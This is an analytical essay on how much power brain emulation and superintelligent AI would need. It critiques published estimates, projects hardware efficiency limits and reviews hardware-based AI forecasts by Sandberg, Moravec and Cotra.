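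For such a detailed model, 80 terawatts was a fair estimate on the hardware of the time, but two adjustments lower it considerably. By Stiefel and Coggan's figures, the Blue Brain computer delivered 5.4 gigaflops per watt, about an eleventh of what the most efficient large supercomputers now achieve on HPL. They also scaled up as if each of the brain's 10^11 neurons were as demanding to simulate as a cortical neuron, though only 16.3 billion are in the cortex. Simulating the cortex alone on current hardware would take about 1.2 terawatts. The same adjustments to the Fugaku run give an estimate of 0.4 terawatts.

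Stiefel and Coggan regard their estimate as a lower bound because the Blue Brain model leaves out many processes, including neuromodulators, changes in protein shape and lasting changes to synapses. Simulating these would take more energy, but it would raise the minimum energy for an intelligent machine only if such a machine needed to reproduce them all.

### From one brain to a superintelligence

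To estimate the power of a superintelligence, Stiefel and Coggan use a formula that they call the Erasi equation, short for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

power of the AI = E × f × G × s

E is the power of one brain, 12 watts, and f is the difference in efficiency between the brain and the computer. G is the number of human brains the AI has to outperform, and s is how many times better it has to be. The paper sets s to 3 and calculates the result for a single brain and for all eight billion people alive in 2022.

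| What the machine has to match | Stiefel and Coggan's ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One brain | 324 TW (implied) | 81 TW |
| Three times one brain | 970 TW | 243 TW |
| Three times eight billion brains | 7.8 × 10^24 W | 1.9 × 10^24 W |

Their highest result is about 2% of the sun's output. Nobody could supply even a quarter of that, so the error in the ratio makes little difference. Multiplying by eight billion matters much more.

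Stiefel and Coggan include all of humanity because people achieve far more in groups than alone. They acknowledge that ten people working together do not produce ten times the output of one person, but their equation still multiplies by the number of people. It also assumes that a superintelligence has to outthink everyone at once. Much of what brains do, such as seeing, walking and following a conversation, is the same from person to person, and a machine would not have to repeat it eight billion times to solve a problem that no person can.

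The factor of 3 comes from the chimpanzee's brain, which is about a third the size of a human's. Stiefel and Coggan expect a superintelligence to be to people what people are to great apes. If tripling the computation was enough to separate humans from chimpanzees, a machine with three times the computation of one human brain would already fit their description. The single-brain result is therefore more relevant.

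Stiefel and Coggan compare the machine's power requirement with the generating capacity of the United States, which was 1.2 terawatts in early 2022. At 970 terawatts, the machine would need about 800 times as much. They claim that under any reasonable assumptions, the requirement remains orders of magnitude above the supply of a large industrial country.

Their own paper gives a reason to doubt this. They allow that a machine might be 1,000 times as efficient if it reproduced the brain's performance without its precise biological detail, but they say this would only reduce the problem. With the corrected ratio, that gain would lower the power needed for three times one brain to 243 gigawatts, a fifth of American generating capacity. Current supercomputers would cut that to about 22 gigawatts if their advantage on HPL carried over. This would still be an enormous amount of power for one machine,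 but well below the national supply.

### Does equal intelligence need equal computation?

All of these results depend on Stiefel and Coggan's premise that a machine can equal human intelligence only if it carries out computations of the same complexity in the same time. They compare this to pulling a cart, which takes the same work over a given distance whether an ox or a car does it.

The comparison fails because physicists can define the work of pulling a cart without mentioning the ox, but the computation a task requires depends on the method. Nobody has measured how much computation the brain does. Stiefel and Coggan warn that FLOP/s may be the wrong measure and call for a new unit, the "bioflop", which researchers have yet to define. In the meantime they use the computation needed to simulate the brain's cells, which is a different quantity from the computation needed to do the brain's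 tasks.

Neurogrid shows how misleading such a substitute can be. A desktop computer drawing perhaps 100 watts could simulate one silicon neuron, which Boahen expected to use less than a millionth of a watt. The computer therefore drew at least 100 million times as much power as the circuit it was simulating. The ratio of 2.7 gigawatts to the brain's 12 watts is similar, at 225 million. But the computer and the neuron were both made of silicon, so the gap between them came from simulating one circuit on another in great detail. A similar gap between a computer and a brain is therefore weak evidence that thinking requires living tissue.

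Sandberg illustrates how widely measures of the brain's computation can differ. In a simple network model that Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf studied, each spike loses about one bit of information. At that rate, a brain whose neurons fire 10^11 times per second in total would discard about 10^11 bits per second, for which the Landauer limit is about 10^-10 watts. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound, and it probably misses most of what neurons do. Simulating a human brain in real time at the Blue Brain model's level of detail, however, would take about 4 × 10^23 operations per second. Anyone who argues that a machine must do "the same amount" of computation as a brain has to specify which of these quantities they mean.

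Sandberg rejects the premise that people and machines need the same energy for a cognitive task. He argues that simpler neuron models can cut energy use by a factor of about 100, and specialised hardware by another factor of 10 to 100. The level at which a system carries out the task matters more. In his example of sorting a list, a person moves each item in a deliberate action that takes seconds, while a computer stores the items compactly and compares two of them in a few steps. Computers can also perform operations that networks of neurons cannot carry out directly, such as inverting a large matrix to find the best values for all the connection strengths in an artificial network.

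He also says that a deep learning system could learn to recognise objects in about a week, many months faster than a baby. Sandberg does not calculate the energy, but a 250-watt graphics card running for a week uses 42 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a 20-watt brain uses in three months. The machine may already have needed no more energy than the brain on this narrow task, although the calculation leaves out the rest of the computer, and the baby was learning much else. Sandberg concludes that the brain's energy use proves only that a system that efficient can exist, and that other systems might perform the same mental tasks with far less energy.

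Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they argue that it would still have to match the complicated relationship between a neuron's inputs and outputs, which highly simplified neurons would not do. They reject clever algorithms as a way around this because they consider them too inflexible to be truly intelligent. They also discount successes at chess, in mazes or in writing text, because these are limited domains.

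This point has some force. Sandberg's examples are narrow, as he acknowledges, and he does not estimate the power that a generally intelligent machine would need, which might be more than he suggests. But Stiefel and Coggan treat any program that performs a task with less computation as a shortcut that doesn't demonstrate intelligence, so it is hard to see what evidence could count against their premise. The Erasi equation shows what follows if the premise is true, but it isn't evidence for the premise.

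Coggan has since repeated the result in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026), which states that mimicking the human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces. The paper does not correct the ratio, and it mentions that the Blue Brain Project has since disbanded. It also says that current chip designs very likely make Agent 4, a superintelligent system in the AI 2027 scenario, physically impossible on energy grounds alone, but it does not calculate Agent 4's energy use. Agent 4 is not a simulated brain, so the Erasi result would apply to it only if equal intelligence required equal computation.

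### A 2026 estimate in graphics chips

According to a 2026 post on an online forum, running one brain emulation at about human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, with a central estimate of 20,000. At 700 watts per chip, the chips would draw 7 to 28 megawatts, with a central estimate of 14. If the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling double the power per chip, the range becomes 14 to 56 megawatts.

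The estimate starts from the more complex scenario of Zanichelli and colleagues, with five compartments per neuron and 1.7 × 10^14 synapses. Adding lasting changes to synapses, so that the emulation could learn, roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the memory. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive, and using 16-bit numbers for much of the work, then reduces the arithmetic to an amount that about 5,000 chips could handle. But the emulation would take up 3.5 petabytes of memory, enough to fill about 44,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

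The central and lower figures therefore depend on deleting many of the weakest synapses to save memory. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still behave correctly without them. Deleting them would be an odd choice in an emulation of a particular person, because they may hold some of what that person has learned.

The forum estimate also looks optimistic about speed. Fudan's simulation, with point neurons and fewer than a third as many synapses, ran 65 times slower than the brain on 14,012 chips. To simulate the larger network in real time on 20,000 chips, each chip would have to process about 160 times as many synapses per second as Fudan's did. H100s are probably faster than Fudan's chips, and the forum estimate assumes less frequent firing, but these advantages would have to be very large to make up the difference.

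The post is also a weak source. Its author wrote it with an AI model, which produced most of the appendix containing the chip calculation, and forum posts are not peer reviewed. Its result is close to the 9 megawatts that an operation count gives for similar neurons, but both calculations rely on similar assumptions, so the agreement adds little support. Still, the post lists its assumptions, so a reader who doubts one can change it and recalculate the total.

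### Checking a new claim

A quick way to test an estimate is to divide its real-time power by the number of neurons and compare the result with actual runs. The table uses 86 billion neurons for the three published totals that assume real time or don't specify a speed. The other rows use each run's energy and size.

| Estimate or run | Joules per neuron per simulated second |
|---|---|
| Boahen, 10 MW | 0.00012 |
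| Forum estimate, 14 MW | 0.00016 |
| Microcircuit on four Graphcore processors | 0.00016 |
| Fudan whole brain | 0.0042 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 97 |
| Krauss, 10 TW | 116 |
| Blue Brain run behind Stiefel and Coggan's estimate | 778 |

The forum estimate allows five-compartment neurons that learn no more energy than the Graphcore system used for point neurons that don't, another sign that it is too low. For any other claim about the power of an artificial brain, a few checks catch most of the errors:

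- Establish whether the claim is about simulating a brain or about matching its abilities. The energy used by simulations can't settle a claim about abilities.
- Find the real-time factor and multiply the power by it.
- Look for the neuron model and the number of synapses. If the author gives neither, the energy per neuron at least suggests what kind of simulation the total could pay for.
- See where the efficiency figure comes from. A figure from HPL will make a brain simulation look far too cheap, and one from a ten-year-old machine may make it look too expensive.
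- Check that the chips have enough memory for all the synapses.
- Redo the arithmetic, then take out any factor that comes from an analogy, such as the eight billion brains, and see whether the conclusion still holds.

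## Projecting when a brain-scale simulation would fit a given power supply

A simulation that draws too much power today may draw an acceptable amount later, because computers keep doing more work per joule. If efficiency doubles every d years, the power needed to run the same simulation at the same speed halves every d years. After t years it has fallen by a factor of 2^(t/d). Setting the result equal to the power available and solving for t gives

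years to wait = doubling time × log2(power needed now ÷ power available)

A zero or negative answer means that the simulation already fits.

Because the calculation uses the logarithm of the power estimate, errors in that estimate have a fairly small effect on the result. If the true figure is ten times as high, the wait grows by 3.3 doubling times, however long it was before. An error in the doubling time matters more because it changes the whole wait in proportion.

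### How fast efficiency doubles

Sandberg takes his doubling time of 1.57 years from Koomey's law, as estimated in 2011 by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, by Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, cites a doubling time of 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and 2.7 years since then. It also cites 2.7 years for graphics chips doing 32-bit arithmetic. The slowdown came roughly when chip makers could no longer lower the voltage with each generation.

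The Green500 gives a similar result for whole machines. Its top machine delivered 5.27 gigaflops per watt in November 2014. Eleven years later, KAIROS led with 73.28 (TOP500, 2025). That is a 13.9-fold improvement, or 3.8 doublings at 2.9 years each. Krauss assumed a doubling time of three years, which Sandberg criticised as too slow, but for supercomputers it has proved more accurate than Sandberg's 1.57 years.

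Almost all of this progress came before 2025. JEDI led the list TOP500 published in November 2024, at 72.7 gigaflops per watt. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that KAIROS was still first in November 2026. The record rose by less than 1% in those two years. Including the year without improvement after KAIROS took the lead lengthens the average doubling time to 3.2 years.

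The Green500 ranks machines by 64-bit arithmetic, but chip makers now design mainly for AI, which can use much shorter numbers. The number of transistors in a multiplier grows with about the square of the number of bits, so a 64-bit multiplier needs roughly 16 times as many as a 16-bit one, and a maker of AI chips has good reason to use the silicon for something else. *Nvidia's green500 dominance continues as France's Kairos super takes efficiency title* (2025) reports that the 64-bit performance of Nvidia's chips has fallen. TOP500, as quoted by ITPro, blames the lack of new supercomputers on AI companies buying up memory and other components, and denies that technical progress has slowed.

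The American supercomputer Lux, new in 2026, is much faster with low-precision numbers than with 64-bit ones. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives its speed as 317 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, up to 20 exaflops with 8-bit numbers and up to 40 exaflops with 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit speed is up to 126 times the 64-bit speed on the same chips. Gains are smaller on a mixed-precision benchmark that still requires an accurate final answer. IT-Online lists speedups of 8 to 12 times for the three American exascale machines and 24 times for SoftBank's CHIE-4.

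### Which trend a neuron simulation follows

A simulator of spiking neurons can use only part of the improvement in low-precision arithmetic. Most voltage calculations have to stay at 32 bits to limit rounding errors, and a simulator rarely multiplies the large blocks of numbers that AI chips handle fastest. Low precision is more promising for synapse strengths, since measurements in the hippocampus suggest that a synapse has only about 5 bits of precision. Storing each strength in 8 bits would save memory and the energy used to move data, though the simulator would still have to store which neuron each synapse leads to.

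For point neurons, moving data uses more energy than arithmetic. Reading one bit from main memory took about 40 picojoules with the 45-nanometre chips of around 2010, and Ho and colleagues list about 5 picojoules in 2023. If the two figures are comparable, efficiency doubled three times in about 13 years, which is slower than the rate of improvement on the Green500.

Results on the cortical microcircuit benchmark have improved faster. Between the V100 result of 2018 and the RTX 4090 result of 2023, which used the same simulator, the energy per synaptic event fell by a factor of 6.4, so efficiency doubled every 1.9 years. Including the Graphcore result of 2026 would shorten the doubling time to 1.5 years, close to Koomey's original rate of 1.57 years. But part of that gain came from moving the synapses onto the chip, which programmers can do only once. A doubling time of 2.9 years seems the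 better guess for hardware alone, though 1.57 years is possible for a while if software also keeps improving.

### Waiting times

The table starts from an efficiency of 60 gigaflops per watt. It uses the 2008 roadmap's requirements for three kinds of simulation: a spiking network, electrophysiology and the metabolome. Twenty megawatts is the power a large supercomputer uses, and one gigawatt is the output of a large power station.

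| FLOP/s | Power needed now | Power available | Doublings | Years at 1.57 per doubling | Years at 2.9 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 17 MW | 20 MW | none | 0 | 0 |
| 10^18 | 17 MW | 1 GW | none | 0 | 0 |
| 10^22 | 167 GW | 20 MW | 13.0 | 20 | 38 |
| 10^22 | 167 GW | 1 GW | 7.4 | 12 | 21 |
| 10^25 | 167 TW | 20 MW | 23.0 | 36 | 67 |
| 10^25 | 167 TW | 1 GW | 17.3 | 27 | 50 |

Fifty times as much power shortens the wait by 5.6 doublings, which is 9 years at the fast rate and 16 at the slow one.

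The zero-year waits are too optimistic, because the figure of 60 gigaflops per watt comes from HPL. A simulation that loses as much speed as leading machines do on HPCG needs up to 100 times the power, which adds 6.6 doublings, or 10 to 19 years, to any row that already has a wait. Measured runs are a safer starting point. At the efficiency of Fudan's whole-brain simulation, point neurons need 364 megawatts in real time, which already fits into a gigawatt and would fit into 20 megawatts after 7 to 12 years. The Graphcore measurement, with its allowance for communication, shortens the wait for 20 megawatts to one to three years. Branching neurons need about a terawatt, so they would fit into a gigawatt after 16 to 29 years and into 20 megawatts after 25 to 45.

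Better software can shorten these waits without new hardware. Cutting the work by a factor of 1,000, as event-driven updating does for synapses in the simplest models, has the same effect as about ten doublings of hardware energy efficiency.

### The Landauer limit

The formula assumes that efficiency can keep doubling for as long as necessary. The most general limit on this doubling comes from the thermodynamics of erasing information.

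A stored bit can be 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), so erasing the bit lowers its entropy by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2, and at temperature T they do this by absorbing heat of at least

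kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. (Published values vary a little through slips. Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10^-21, which is kT without the factor ln 2, and Sandberg prints 1.3 × 10^-21 for body temperature, where the right value is 3.0 × 10^-21. Neither slip changes their conclusions.)

The Landauer limit on arithmetic depends on how many bits each operation erases. A 32-bit operation that discards both of its inputs erases at most 64 bits, which takes 1.8 × 10^-19 joules at the limit and allows 5 × 10^18 operations per joule. The most demanding row of the waiting table, 10^25 FLOP/s on 20 megawatts, requires 5 × 10^17 operations per joule, about a tenth of that, so every row stays within the limit.

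Cooling the computer doesn't reduce the total energy needed. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at room temperature, but even an ideal refrigerator uses 99 joules to move each joule of heat from 3 kelvin to room temperature, which cancels the gain. Nobody has built a practical reversible computer, but one could in principle go below the limit, because it would never erase its intermediate results and could recover most of the energy used to represent them.

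### The limit of conventional chips

Conventional chips will reach other limits long before Landauer's. Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum energy efficiency of these chips by adding up the least energy that transistors and wires could use and that leakage could waste. They assumed 4-bit arithmetic to get an optimistic upper bound on efficiency.

For the transistors, Ho and colleagues multiplied the energy per switch by the number of switches per operation. A transistor that holds a bit reliably needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy, and a conventional chip turns all of it into heat. Based on earlier studies, they used a range of 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch. A simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in a typical operation, so the minimum is about 30 switches. A real chip also needs circuits to control the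 multipliers. They calculated from the H100's transistor count and speed that this overhead is roughly tenfold, and set the maximum at 3,000 switches. This gives 3.3 × 10^14 to 1.1 × 10^18 operations per joule, with a geometric midpoint of 1.9 × 10^16.

Accounting for the energy used by wires lowers this estimate. The energy needed to charge a wire depends on its capacitance, which has hardly changed per centimetre in one or two decades. Better insulating materials could reduce this capacitance by a factor of four at most. With all three sources of energy use included, Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips.

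A factor of 200 is 7.6 doublings. Starting from 2023, conventional chips would reach the limit by about 2035 at the fast rate and 2045 at the slow one. The estimate is rough, given the 3,000-fold range for transistors alone, but a limit ten times as high would add only 3.3 doublings.

The next table compares this limit with the efficiency required in each row. The last column adjusts the limit for 32-bit arithmetic by assuming that the number of transistors grows with the square of the number of bits, as Ho and colleagues assume for multipliers. This lowers the limit by a factor of 64, to about 7 × 10^13 operations per joule.

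| Simulation and power available | Operations per joule needed | Relative to the 4-bit limit | Relative to the 32-bit limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP/s, 1 GW | 10^9 | far below | far below |
| 10^18 FLOP/s, 20 MW | 5 × 10^10 | far below | far below |
| 10^22 FLOP/s, 1 GW | 10^13 | 0.2% | 14% |
| 10^22 FLOP/s, 20 MW | 5 × 10^14 | 11% | **7 times too high** |
| 10^25 FLOP/s, 1 GW | 10^16 | **2 times too high** | **136 times too high** |
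| 10^25 FLOP/s, 20 MW | 5 × 10^17 | **106 times too high** | **6,800 times too high** |

The waits of 27 to 67 years for 10^25 FLOP/s therefore depend on efficiency doublings that conventional chips probably can't deliver. An electrophysiology-level simulation would fit within 20 megawatts only if most of its arithmetic could use numbers of 8 bits or fewer, which is doubtful for voltages. It would fit within a gigawatt, but only by using up most of the remaining improvement in efficiency. A metabolome-level simulation would need much more power, a method that needs much less computation, or a different kind of hardware.

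### Whether the brain is near a physical limit

Researchers disagree about how far any hardware could improve on the brain's 20 watts. One calculation puts the brain close to its physical limits, while another puts it a factor of about 100 billion away.

The first comes from Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware. His *Brain Efficiency* (2022) estimates the least energy that a brain's synapses and wiring could use. He treats the effect of a spike at a synapse as an analogue multiplication with about 8 bits of precision. Each charged particle in an analogue circuit is subject to random noise, so the circuit gets its precision by averaging over many particles. In a synapse, these are ions crossing a membrane. Cannell calculates that 8 bits require about 100,000 ions at around 0.1 electronvolts each, or 1.6 × 10^-15 joules per multiplication. With 2 × 10^14 synapses each receiving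 a spike every two seconds, the minimum is 0.16 watts, and Cannell allows for a range of 0.1 to 1 watt.

He then adds the energy needed to send signals through the wiring, which in his model is up to one electronvolt per nanometre. Sending 10 bits per second along all the brain's axons and dendrites takes another 0.1 to 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual power consumption at 10 watts, which would be within about one order of magnitude of the minimum power for a computer of its size.

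Sandberg's calculation starts from the finding that each spike in a simple network model loses about one bit of information.

| | Sandberg | Cannell |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One spike | One multiplication at a synapse |
| Units per second | 10^11 | 10^14 |
| Least energy per unit (joules) | 3 × 10^-21 | 1.6 × 10^-15 |
| Least power for these units (watts) | 3 × 10^-10 | 0.16 |
| Least power for wiring (watts) | none | 0.1 to 1 |
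| A 20-watt brain relative to the total | 7 × 10^10 times | 17 to 77 times |

Cannell counts a thousand times as many units of work as Sandberg and assigns each about half a million times as much energy. Both estimates can be right because they measure different things. Sandberg's is the heat that thermodynamics requires for the information his network model erases, whatever the machine is made of. Cannell's is the energy needed by a machine that represents signals with many noisy particles, sends them along ordinary wires and turns all the energy of each bit into heat. That describes a brain quite well, but there are other ways to compute.

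Several people challenged Cannell on this in 2023. One, who writes as DaemonicSigil, argues in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that a machine can recover part of the energy that represents a bit, so it can compute reliably without giving off much heat. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally requires erasing at most 16 bits, for which the Landauer minimum is 0.3 electronvolts, compared with thousands for Cannell's analogue version. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

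The physicist Steven Byrnes challenged the wiring model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. A wire could carry a signal reliably at less than a millivolt, but transistors need around 500 millivolts to switch, and chips use the higher voltage for both. Since energy rises with the square of the voltage, the wires consume up to a million times the energy they need. Running them at the lower voltage would require tiny voltage converters at each transistor, or a new kind of switch. Byrnes thinks the physics is sound but doesn't expect a commercial chip any time soon.

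*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the account of a prize for checking Cannell's claims, gives a counterexample that is harder to dismiss. An ordinary coaxial cable 100 metres long would lose about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than Cannell's lower bound of 10. The calculation leaves out the electronics at either end, and such a cable can't fit on a chip, but the example still shows that Cannell's bound is not a law of physics. The prize's organiser, who had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it after the contest.

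Cannell replied to DaemonicSigil that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. Read that way, his claim is about engineering and is plausible though far from proven. It is also sensitive to the assumed 8-bit precision. Each bit multiplies the number of particles by about four, so at the 5 bits measured in the hippocampus, the minimum for synapses would be 64 times lower. Cannell answers that the most precise synapses account for most of the total.

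The two camps are much closer on conventional chips. Cannell estimates that graphics chips are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their practical limit, compared with the factor of 200 from Ho and colleagues. (Erdil, who co-wrote that estimate, was also among the prizewinners.) The waiting times depend on this factor and hardly at all on the brain's efficiency, since even 20 megawatts is a million times what the brain uses.

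### Sandberg's model of when emulation arrives

A forecast of brain emulation has to combine the hardware trend with everything else an emulation needs. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) did this by drawing the uncertain quantities at random 100,000 times and recording when an emulation became possible in each scenario.

Each draw combines a level of biological detail near electrophysiology, a hardware budget between a million and a billion dollars, and a curve for future computing power per dollar, which is fitted to past data and eventually levels off. The hardware is ready when the budget can buy enough computing power to run one emulation in real time. In each draw, serious work on scanning begins within 30 years and succeeds a decade later, give or take ten years. Work on turning a scan into a working model starts at the same time, but its completion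 date has a spread of 30 years. Emulation arrives when the hardware, the scanning and the modelling are all ready.

Half of the successful scenarios succeeded before 2064, and the middle half did so between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% succeeded before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all scenarios, the hardware never became good enough. These shares depend heavily on the data behind the hardware curve. With an older data set, hardware fell short in 51% of scenarios, and neuroscience was most often last in the successful ones.

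Sandberg also used Koomey's law to estimate the energy an emulation would need. Most scenarios needed far more power than a brain uses, and some needed more than the world's electricity production. These estimates did not affect the projected arrival date, so an emulation counted as possible even if nobody could have supplied the power for it.

At the assumed 1.57 years per doubling, the Green500 record would have risen 200-fold between 2014 and 2026, to about 1,050 gigaflops per watt, but it rose only 14-fold. The budget ceiling also now looks too low. ITPro reports that the two largest AI data centres have the computing power of 2.1 million H100 chips. Even at $500 each, those chips would cost more than a billion dollars. A project with a larger budget could buy enough hardware sooner, but the chips available then would be less efficient, so power would be a more serious constraint than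 the model suggests.

Sandberg left out memory because he expected machines to have enough of it many years before they had enough processing power. This still holds for an electrophysiological simulation, which by the roadmap's figures needs the memory of about two El Capitans and the arithmetic capacity of more than 5,000. But a spiking network's memory requirement determines the size of the machine, so memory can't be left out there.

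The upper tail of the hardware forecast is unrealistic. At the top of its 90% range, a dollar in 2100 buys 3 × 10^52 instructions per second, while a physical limit that Sandberg cites allows about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter. Sandberg advised readers to be very skeptical of the predictions and described the model as little more than a combination of his own guesses. It is still useful for seeing which guess affects the forecast most. The median of 2064 matches the slow estimate of a 38-year wait for simulating electrophysiology on 20 megawatts, but the match doesn't confirm either result, because both calculations assume the same level of detail.

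### Scanning and fitting the model

In more than 40% of Sandberg's successful scenarios, the hardware was ready but something else delayed the emulation. The dates in the waiting table are therefore the earliest at which power would stop being an obstacle, and are a poor guide to when anyone could run an emulation.

Since 2014, researchers have progressed to scanning a whole fruit fly brain. A complete map of a human brain would show mainly shapes and connections, but a model also needs values such as the density of each type of ion channel and the strength of each synapse. If each of the roadmap's 10^15 compartments had just one unknown value, researchers would have 10^15 values to infer. They would have to work out how to read these values from the scan, then check the result against recordings of living neurons.

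Sandberg considered this the hardest part to predict, because no one can know how long an open scientific problem will take to solve before understanding what kind of problem it is. He noted that the amount of warning would depend on whether hardware or neuroscience comes last. If hardware comes last, emulations of smaller animals will already work, and the human version will follow at a pace people can foresee. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could arrive when there are already enough computers to run many emulations. In his model, a million dollars of hardware could usually run fewer than a thousand emulations at that point, but sometimes billions. This count leaves out the electricity each emulation would need. Conventional chips have only seven or eight doublings left, so a surplus of billions would require hardware that no one yet knows how to build.

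## What power supply implies for AI timelines

The waiting times for brain emulation do not apply to AI that works in some other way. Forecasters have still often used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when human-level AI of any kind will arrive. Many of these forecasts are hardware-limited timelines, in which AI arrives once someone can afford enough computing. To find the date, the forecaster estimates how much computing the AI needs, how much a buyer would pay and how fast prices fall. This assumes that the software will be ready by then. Grace (2015) makes the weaker claim that human-level AI is unusually likely to appear when human-level hardware arrives, even though researchers disagree about how much hardware matters.

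### Moravec's estimates from the retina

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing speed by scaling up from the retina. Robot vision programs could already do the retina's job, which is to detect about a million edges and movements ten times per second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. At 60 gigaflops per watt, a computer of that speed would draw about 1.7 kilowatts, so power was not an obstacle in this forecast.

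Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how his estimates had changed since the 1970s.

| Period | Method | Operations per second | Machine and expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 10^12 | A million linked chips, in about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| Late 1970s | Same | 10^12 | A supercomputer, in about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer, by 2020 or 2030 |
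| 1990s | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer, by about 2030 |

The computing requirement rose a hundredfold, but the predicted date was delayed far more by the drop in the assumed budget from billions of dollars to a thousand dollars. Moravec had concluded that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to do the work of one person.

The hardware Moravec predicted probably arrived on time. AI Impacts' 2015 prices and price trend imply that $1,000 would buy 10^14 operations per second by about 2025. But a $1,000 computer still can't do everything a person can. The most capable AI systems run in data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars, a kind of spending Moravec had ruled out.

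Moravec did foresee why such spending could make sense. A robot's learning can be copied, so a large computer at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in each robot, could do the training for all of them. One training run can then pay for itself across millions of copies. In an exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, and pointed out that if it did, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed it up. AI companies have since given supercomputers to a small number of researchers.

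### What human-level hardware would have cost in 2015

AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* estimated that hardware matching the brain's arithmetic cost between $100,000 and $30 quadrillion, assuming the brain performs 10^13.5 to 10^25 FLOP/s. For hardware matching the brain's communication, the estimate was $200 million to $7 billion, or $4,700 to $170,000 per hour over a five-year hardware life.

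Only the hourly price for communication explicitly includes energy. The hardware alone costs $11,000 for each billion links followed per second, or 25 cents per hour over five years, and energy raises that to 26 cents. Rounding makes the exact share uncertain, but electricity was at most a small part of the total.

AI Impacts also estimated a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, meaning hardware that performs as many computations per second as a brain at a similar cost. If it did exist, it wasn't enough to produce human-level AI.

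A machine that can run an AI may be far too small to train it. Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes*, which summarises Carlsmith's estimates, gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which trained on about five million games of Go. Playing one game takes very little computing by comparison.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made training the centre of the forecast. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. For most of her estimates she used this formula:

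training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does for each second of experience at human speed. H is the horizon length, roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change in the model's behaviour was an improvement. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. K × P^α is the number of examples needed, with α about 0.8.

Cotra based F on an estimate of the brain's computation. She put the brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, near the middle of Carlsmith's range, and assumed that an artificial system would need ten times as much. She derived the number of parameters from the same figure by assuming the ratio of computation to parameters found in existing neural networks, and got about 3 × 10^14, close to the number of synapses in a brain. Because a larger F also means more parameters and therefore more examples, a tenfold error in the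 brain estimate changes the training requirement about a hundredfold.

Horizon length was her largest uncertainty. The formula gives about 10^31 FLOP with the shortest horizons and about 10^38 FLOP with horizons of years. At 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, the lower figure corresponds to 10^15 seconds, or 32 million years, of experience.

Cotra combined this formula with cruder comparisons and gave each a weight.

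| What sets the training requirement | Typical estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network with short horizons | from about 10^31 | 20% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | about 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network with medium or long horizons | up to about 10^38 | 45% |
| All animal brains since neurons evolved | 10^41 | 10% |
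| More than any of these | above 10^41 | 10% |

(The genome estimate assumes one example per parameter and a horizon of five years.)

The evolution estimate multiplies 10^16 seconds of animal history by 10^25 FLOP/s, roughly the combined computation of 10^21 nematode worms. A single human lifetime comes to only 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied that by 1,000 because existing systems already needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from text that would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. She also reduced the probability of requirements below 10^27 FLOP, reasoning that companies would already have trained a transformative system if it took so little computation.

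Cotra used energy in this argument only as an analogy. She compared the brain's FLOP/s to the energy an organism uses while it lives, and a lifetime's computation to the energy needed to make the organism. Human technology typically takes 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as its natural counterpart, and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. She took this as one more reason to expect AI training to be much less efficient than growing up. Otherwise, electricity affects her forecast only through the price of computing.

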